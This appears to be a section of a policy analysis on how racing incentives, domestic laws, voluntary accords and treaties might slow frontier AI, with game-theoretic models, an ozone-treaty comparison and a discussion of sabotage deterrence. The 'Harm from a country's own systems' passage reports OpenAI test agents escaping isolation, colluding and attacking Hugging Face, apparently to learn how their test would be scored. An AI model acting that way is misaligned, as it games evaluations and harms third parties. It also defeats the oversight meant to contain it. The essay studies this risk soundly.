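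A government that sees the danger still has to act through companies that compete with one another. Each company can make money by getting ahead of its competitors, but it doesn't bear the losses that fall on them or on the public.

The model of three laboratories in one country, in which racing takes 18 months and a common rule 69, shows how large the effect could be. Gan asks when a company would accept one more month of delay. Let *v* be the hazard that the month would remove if every company took it. With *N* companies, one company that waits alone removes only *v*/*N*. Waiting costs it *i*, the monthly discount on money that arrives later, and also some of its chance of winning the commercial prize, which is worth *c*(*N* − 1)/*N*. So it waits only if

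*v* > *Ni* + (*N* − 1)*c*.

A rule that delays every company equally leaves their chances of winning unchanged and removes the whole of *v*, so the companies as a group gain from a month's delay whenever *v* exceeds *i*. With Gan's figures of 0.25 percent for *i* and 3.75 percent for *c*, three racing companies would each refuse a month's delay unless it removed a hazard of about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, they would accept the delay if it removed more than 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, because discounting and the uncounted hazard together account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent.

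| What the companies do | Computing power for capability research | Time to AI that surpasses human scientists | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06%, others 35% | 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
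| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, a company that slows down alone lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction if every company were required to keep to the same pace. The modeled risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four, so caution is harder for a country with many strong developers than for one with few.

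Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how fierce competition must be if companies choose that pace freely, not that it is this fierce. The 75 percent risk at full speed is also an assumption. If the risk is 25 percent, a common rule still brings it below 4 percent, but the contest then explains 44 percent of the difference instead of 65, averaged over the two orders of removing the contest and the uncounted hazard. The common rule also serves only the companies' joint interest, leaving out what customers would gain from faster progress and what the public would lose in a catastrophe. A government with a large *L* would probably want to go slower still.

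It couldn't use all of that time with a foreign rival close behind. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could halt for roughly 12 months before China caught up. If the companies can delay by no more than 12 months, the best common pace still carries a 47 percent risk.

The companies in this model race even though it includes no foreign rival, which supports Grace's warning against inferring a state's incentives from the speed of its developers. American companies may be moving fast because they are competing with one another. Congress could change that without Beijing's agreement because it can bind all of these companies, whereas no government can bind all the countries in an international race.

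In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) describes an opposing force, a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices help a company recruit. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Anthropic also accepted outside evaluators with access like an employee's before the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

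That is some evidence that companies copy good behaviour, but a company gives up far less by taking on an evaluator than by losing its lead. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### Harm from a country's own systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

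The break-in illustrates premise 1 fairly directly, because an American company's systems harmed another company in the United States with no help from China. It falls well short of loss of control as defined here, since people regained control of the agents and the damage was limited. It shows that advanced systems can act together against their developer's wishes, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a far stronger system would do so or how bad the result would be.

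OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). If the state wins, OpenAI will have to take into account some of the harm it causes to others, and other developers will take note. This is the usual way for governments to correct an externality without dictating how fast companies work.

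Liability handles the largest risks poorly, for the same reason that Tan's deposit does. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, and after a real loss of control there might be no court to sue in. Liability may still help indirectly if the precautions that prevent small escapes also make large ones less likely.

### Rules adopted without a treaty

If states have their own reasons for caution, some should already be restraining their companies without a treaty, which is the first step in Tegmark's sequence.

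By December 2026 the United States and China had both introduced or announced domestic AI rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the one in Illinois. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) gives the timetable for the White House accord, and *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (the Chinese outlet ifeng, 2026) reports on Beijing's plans.

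| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | takes effect in January 2027 | published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | takes effect in January 2027 | duties similar to those in the other two states, and independent audits every year from 2028 |
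| White House accord | voluntary, signed in September 2026 | safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January |
| China | announced in November 2026 | faster legislation, safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems |

The three state laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires that someone check it. None of them limits what a company may build or how quickly. A published framework might restrain a company that promised in it to stop at some level of danger, but the company chooses what to promise. New York's law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

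These laws help with the first half of premise 5. A government can't weigh a risk that only the developer knows about, and incident reports and audits help it learn about such risks. But the laws do almost nothing for the second half, control over the developers.

Fear of China is not an obvious reason for California's legislature to require only disclosure, because the state has no army to worry about and no rival that might conquer it. But its industry could move elsewhere, and it would get only part of the benefit of any restraint it imposed. American states may be too small to decide well whether to require more.

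The White House accord covers leading developers across the country, but it is voluntary. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. The accord does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

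Gan uses the model of three companies to estimate what such measures could achieve. Suppose the accord led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent. Because this would make development much safer at the old pace, each company responds by going faster. It raises capability research from 50 to 75 percent of its computing power, leaving none for customers. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. The same safety effort combined with a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 percent.

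The effect is similar if audits make safety research more productive rather than more plentiful. The companies then cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain by racing harder. So in the model the accord could still do a lot of good, but it doesn't slow the companies down, and turning its four layers into law wouldn't change that. Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their work or whether they would persuade a company to delay a particular release. A good auditor might, though the accord would leave the company free to refuse.

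China's plan could turn out stronger than any of the American measures, or weaker, because the economic planning agency's announcement doesn't settle what the standards will forbid. Standards for the whole life cycle of a system could cover its development as well as its sale, which is what Tegmark asks for. Some people close to the Chinese leadership appear to see the danger, since Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned the same month that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

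Both countries have therefore begun with domestic rules, as Tegmark's sequence predicts, but so far the rules mostly help governments monitor AI. This could be an early stage of the sequence, since regulators of other dangerous industries have often asked for information before setting limits. But one would also expect such rules from governments that want to look careful without slowing down.

The lack of restraint doesn't by itself refute the argument for unilateral caution. A government might let its companies continue because it thinks the risk is tiny, because it can't make them stop, or because it has weighed the risk and prefers to race. Only the last reason would count against premises 3 and 4. Inability is the least convincing explanation for Washington, which showed in the Mythos case that it can stop a powerful system when it fears hackers and foreign users. The remaining question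 is whether it fears the system itself in the same way.

### The companies ask for limits

In September 2026 the companies began to ask for limits themselves. Amodei (2026) called for slower development that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday.

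Washington was slow to take up the offer, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, gave CBS News two reasons: the fears were "becoming a panic", and safety was the developers' job (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026) welcomed that challenge in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, published on the conservative site Townhall.

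Sacks is right that a company doesn't need permission to slow down, and Anthropic soon did so. But a company that asks for a law may want its competitors to slow down too, which it can't bring about alone. If the companies agreed among themselves on a slower pace, they might break competition law. Gan notes that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns, so the companies may well need something like permission to slow down together.

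Amodei's November essay goes further than the accord. He proposes legislation built on five elements:

- assessments of a model's risks
- testing and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without people
- pacing the frontier as a whole.

Under the speed limit described in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government would also be able to block training or releases. The power to block would be a real restraint, but nothing like it is in force or agreed in the United States. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before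 crossing each threshold.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, a period that may grow over time. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had since fallen below their initial price. A company in that position can give up weeks more easily than months, roughly as Gan's model predicts.

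In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) says that Amodei's proposed slowdown is far too small. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to about 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) partly supports his view. Using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

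The United States could at least accept a four-month delay alone without losing its lead, because China would probably need longer than that to catch up even if the United States stopped entirely. The timing also matters, however, because waiting after every new AI model adds the most delay when new models arrive fastest, and in Gan's two-country model a slowdown at that late stage could raise the global risk.

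Amodei's case for the plan is only partly the selfish case for unilateral caution. He wants American law to bind American companies now, before any agreement with China, because he thinks their systems could slip out of control. But he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls that hold China back. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Like Aschenbrenner, he would use America's lead to make time for caution, but he would do so sooner and by law.

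Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones can, and all of the companies now asking for limits are large. A rule that applied only above a high threshold of capability or revenue, as New York's does, would address much of this objection.

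Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the rules might reduce the danger. In Gan's model, a country with fewer companies races less, so regulatory capture that left fewer companies would make it safer, though the model doesn't measure the harm from reduced competition. People who distrust the companies have more reason to worry about who would write the risk thresholds and who would pay the evaluators.

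Sacks disputes the size of the danger, the need for a law and the companies' motives. None of these objections depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. If the administration shares his view, a promise of Chinese restraint would not be enough to make it slow American companies, because it doesn't accept that it is running a serious risk at home. Defenders of unilateral caution would then have to persuade the administration that the evidence shows a serious danger before they could argue about strategy.

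Many employees of AI companies already accept that there is a danger. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that someone could slow it if necessary, but they did not ask the government to halt anything.

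The signatories know the systems well, and many of them would lose money if development slowed, which makes the letter more credible than a similar one from outsiders. But it comes from the employees most willing to sign, who may not represent their colleagues. The letter also gives only partial support to the idea that a state can deal with the danger on its own, because the employees asked for an international effort even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies that an American law could have bound.

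## What an agreement adds when each side already has reason to hold back

If the United States and China each conclude that their own most advanced systems are too dangerous to finish, they might still want an agreement, for up to four reasons. How much each reason matters depends on whether a state would race if its rival did (an assurance game) or hold back regardless (a harmony game).

| What the agreement does | Assurance game | Harmony game |
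|---|---|---|
| Shows each side that the other is holding back | essential | unnecessary |
| Lets the leader hold back for longer than its lead lasts | essential | unnecessary |
| Makes each side count the harm it could do to the other | useful | useful once the risk has fallen |
| Stops other countries from building | useful | useful |

A state in a harmony game doesn't need to watch its rival and doesn't mind being overtaken, so the first two reasons for an agreement don't apply. In an assurance game, the second reason matters a great deal, because only a mutual pause can last the two or three years needed to bring the risk in Gan's model down to single digits.

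The third reason can return as safety research succeeds. Suppose two states each have *V* = 1 and *L* = 9, and an escape from either one costs the other 9 as well. If a late system is as dangerous as an early one (*r* = 1), both hold back at a risk of 15 percent whatever the other does. If the risk falls to 8 percent some years later, each state expects to gain 0.20 by building alone, but doing so exposes the other to an expected loss of 0.72, before counting what the other loses by being beaten. A promise to wait until the risk is below 5.3 percent would prevent this. The two states could probably agree on that figure more easily early on, while neither wants to build.

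### What it costs to watch a rival

*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that two states face a prisoner's dilemma and works out when they would pay for the inspections that an agreement between them needs. In that game, neither state has a selfish reason to hold back alone.

Each country values its survival at 1 and control of the decisive technology at 4. They split that control evenly unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

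| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **State advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If the two countries pay for monitoring and inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0, as in an open race. If inspectors miss the advance or catch it too late, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even when a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

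The monitoring needed to deter cheating depends on the response window, *w*, the number of months in which a finding still comes early enough to matter. Inspectors must be able to detect a violation at an average rate of at least 0.383/*w* findings a month. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times that rate, and mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits are equal when *w* is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement is worth.

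The window shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply. Neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later would run faster. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it waits a year to cheat, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries would no longer find the agreement worthwhile. That date changes a lot under other assumptions.

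| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | cannot start |
| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research at 27% of the leader's pace, not 13% | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research at 42% of the leader's pace | 2.5 |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |

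If China's own research runs at about a third of the American pace, the limit is between 2.5 and 8 months. At half the monitoring cost, it would be more than a year in both of those rows. Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, so the exact number of months means little. The finding that the window shrinks is more solid, and it is a problem for any long pause. Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, the two countries would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors counted chips and training runs were confined to audited data centres. Inspections would have to get faster or cheaper as the pause went on.

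The last row of the table shows how an agreement's terms can make it last longer. If the follower matches the leader's safety research, the risk that remains after a 36-month mutual pause falls by about a third in Gan's simulation. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side then has less to gain by cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Checking the safety research adds to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer than the original unless that cost rises by more than 27 percent.

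If a country building alone ran a 35 percent risk of losing control instead of 20 percent, neither side would be tempted to cheat, because advancing while the other paused would be worth 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. Inspectors would only have to reassure each country that the other was holding back. If the risk when both build were also above about 58 percent, each country would hold back even if its rival raced ahead. Evidence that persuaded both governments of such risks could therefore save them most of the cost of inspection.

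### When a cautious state cannot threaten to race

Monitoring deters cheating in Gan's game only because the other country would respond by resuming the race, which gives it a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for waiting. A very cautious state might prefer to wait, as Gan shows by replacing the game's mild risks with those of the main simulation, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than race, so its threat to resume is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race survivable enough, and cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4.

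Unilateral caution may not lead smoothly to an agreement. If both states would hold back regardless, neither needs to threaten the other. But if only one would, it can't credibly threaten to race as punishment, and a less cautious rival can take advantage of that. The cautious state then needs another penalty that it would be willing to impose, such as cutting off trade or chip supplies.

### Giving safety knowledge away

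A state can also make its rival's system safer without asking for anything in return. The benefit is largest if both countries will eventually finish building their systems and the first to finish can't protect itself from the second. In Gan's model of that case, the risk is still 94 percent after the leader's longest solo pause, but it falls to 47 percent if the follower adds half of the leader's safety progress to its own.

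Sharing helps little unless the leader has learned something worth sharing. When both countries race at full speed, the leader has had little time to learn, and the same sharing lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. When the leader instead goes slowly throughout and spends a quarter of its computing power on safety, sharing cuts the risk from 90 to 35 percent. Caution and sharing therefore work much better together. If the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, sharing is worth far less, because the follower's system accounts for only 10 of the 29 percentage points of risk after a solo pause.

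In this model, safety research never makes AI more capable, so giving it to the follower can't speed the follower up. In practice it might, because a method that gets a system to follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. The effect may be modest, however, since making the follower's own research 10 percent faster would shorten the year for which the leader can halt by only about 0.6 months.

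Sharing methods can do more damage if it leads the rival to build when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a rival has the same *V* and *L* as before, and *r* is again 1. At a risk of 15 percent, it holds back on its own. If shared methods lower its risk to 8 percent, it builds, and a state that was safe from it now expects to lose 1.64. If the rival was going to build at 15 percent anyway, sharing the same methods reduces the state's expected loss from 2.20 to 1.64. So a state should share freely with a rival that is already racing, but more carefully with one that is holding back only out of fear.

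The safest information for a state to share with a rival is bad news about AI, such as reports of accidents, tests that expose dangerous behaviour and evidence that a popular safety method fails. These help the rival see its own risk but do little to make its systems more useful. If they change the rival's mind about building, they will probably make it more cautious.

### A treaty that followed self-interest

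In an earlier case, the destruction of the ozone layer, the United States gained by acting alone and still wanted a treaty. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the chemicals.

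The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) assessed rules to carry out the treaty and also covered the case in which no other country took part. The money columns below give its estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars. The forecasts of ozone loss are from Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), which draws on Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*.

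| | Benefits | Costs | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would have brought the United States benefits worth about 65 times the cost even if it had acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, concludes that the Montreal Protocol did not present the country with a prisoner's dilemma, since it had no reason to cheat. He grants that the figures are open to question and that the agency may have had an interest in making the treaty look good.

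These estimates came out almost a year after the treaty was signed, so they can't explain the decision to sign. The White House had a similar calculation earlier, though not for acting alone. Papers from May 1987, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), put the benefits of the first cuts in the draft treaty at about 100 times their cost. The same papers warn that American action alone would not protect the ozone layer, because the country accounted for only 27 percent of world use. That warning is compatible with the later estimate, because a state can gain enormously from restraint that fails to solve the problem. If the United States had acted alone, the ozone loss by 2100 would have been almost as bad as with no controls, but the delay would have saved many American lives in the meantime.

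A treaty was therefore worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States at no extra cost, if other countries joined. Many of them saw less to gain. Britain, France and Italy urged delay, and Britain was protecting a large chemical producer. Poorer countries expected to need more CFCs and had not caused most of the damage. They got ten extra years before their cuts began and access to a fund that started with about $400 million. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made staying out much less profitable. So the agreement mainly dealt with third states and with harm across borders, the two problems that remain in a harmony game.

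American companies had their own reason to want the treaty. A court had ordered the EPA to decide by December 1987 whether to propose further domestic rules, and the White House papers list avoiding a disadvantage to American industry as an important aim of the negotiations. DuPont, the largest producer, worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty, and it stood to sell substitutes to countries inside. This fits Tegmark's sequence, in which domestic rules come first, and suggests that the sequence might work because companies bound by rules at home want their foreign competitors bound too.

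The comparison with AI fails on the point that matters most for unilateral caution, which is how much a state loses by holding back alone. Cutting CFCs cost the United States $21 billion whether or not anyone else did the same. Making more CFCs gave a rival no military advantage, so its refusal to act made American restraint less effective but no more expensive. With AI, holding back may put a state at little disadvantage if its rival does too, but at a great disadvantage if it doesn't. Cheating on CFCs also did harm slowly. A country that secretly made them for a year would have thinned the ozone layer slightly, whereas a year of secret AI development might give a country a decisive lead.

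The danger from ozone loss was also easier to accept. Scientists still disagreed in 1987 about how much ozone had been lost, but people understood skin cancer, and consumers had cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half before the ban. DuPont could expect to replace CFCs with something that did the same job. Tegmark's controllable "tool AI" might similarly replace superintelligence, but it would not offer the military dominance that some people want from superintelligence.

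Sunstein contrasts Montreal with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Influential studies at the time suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States more than the country would gain, even if every party complied, and it refused to ratify the agreement. An American administration that thinks the risk from its own AI is close to zero would see an AI treaty in much the same way. Better inspection would not change its mind, because it would expect little benefit from the treaty even with full compliance.

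### If one builder anywhere is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that self-interest gives states a reason for caution, but still think only a worldwide ban would be enough. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a government which understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead, because nobody can yet control a superintelligence and building one is therefore suicide. They think people who expect countries to break a treaty are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

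This describes a harmony game among well-informed states. Yudkowsky and Soares want monitoring and enforcement because some states may not be well informed, and one such state is enough to cause disaster. For example, if ten countries could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of understanding the danger, there would be only about a 60 percent chance that all ten held back.

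On this pessimistic view, a state's own restraint is nearly worthless once someone else builds dangerous AI, while getting the other builder to stop would save almost everything. People who hold this view should therefore want their own country to stop, but put most of their effort into stopping everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares would permit military force against a country that went ahead with superintelligence despite every warning. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, and point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. North Korea supports their case less than they suggest, because it shows not only that a reckless government can avoid suicide but also that it can build a forbidden weapon in spite of the major powers. With superintelligence, it is the building that has to be prevented. Iran also had no nuclear weapons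 to retaliate with. A ban enforced by the United States and China together might hold smaller countries back, but neither could strike the other at so little risk.

Whether force is justified depends on the size of the risk. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, a limited war to prevent it is the lesser evil. If the risk is 10 percent, a nuclear war started over a data centre could easily be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Two governments that each have selfish reasons to hold back at home may therefore still disagree about how hard to press a third government.

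### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a way to restrain rivals without relying on a treaty. They argue that a state has reason to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not the rival keeps control of it, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let the rival dominate everyone else. Each side can therefore expect the other to sabotage a project that comes too close, first by secretly corrupting training runs and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

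A government that considers racing too dangerous can't credibly threaten to race if another state cheats. A threat of sabotage would solve this problem, because the government might well be willing to carry it out. In Gan's example, even a one-in-three chance of reducing the cheating state's payoff to what it would get from an open race would be enough to deter it. The prospect of attack also gives each state another selfish reason to keep its own project modest.

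In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that any of this would work. He objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure how far the other's AI had advanced, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that expected an attack might also rush to finish its own AI first. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, in what Mazarr and two colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

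The objection about targets is fairly weak, because a saboteur might need to disable only the leading project. The missing threshold is a more serious problem, because sabotage deters a government only if it knows what will provoke an attack, and AI improves in many small steps, none of which is clearly worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues would address this with clearly communicated steps of escalation, openness about data centres, and sites far from cities. Those measures would help, but rivals would have to discuss most of them with each other, so the strategy needs some of the cooperation it was supposed to replace.

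Instead of sabotage, Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI. Both would also improve their intelligence gathering and make their societies more resilient, while the United States would keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. The proposal assumes that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can disarm the other. If so, coming second would be less of a disaster, and a state could be more cautious at home than Mazarr asks. If progress is sudden, each side would have the most reason to break its promises.

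Neither strategy does much to reduce the danger from a state's own systems in the years before anyone makes an obvious bid for dominance. A rival will not bomb a laboratory to prevent the sort of accident that OpenAI's agents caused in July, and a promise not to attack leaves the laboratory free to carry on. At that stage, only the government of the country where the laboratory operates can slow it down.
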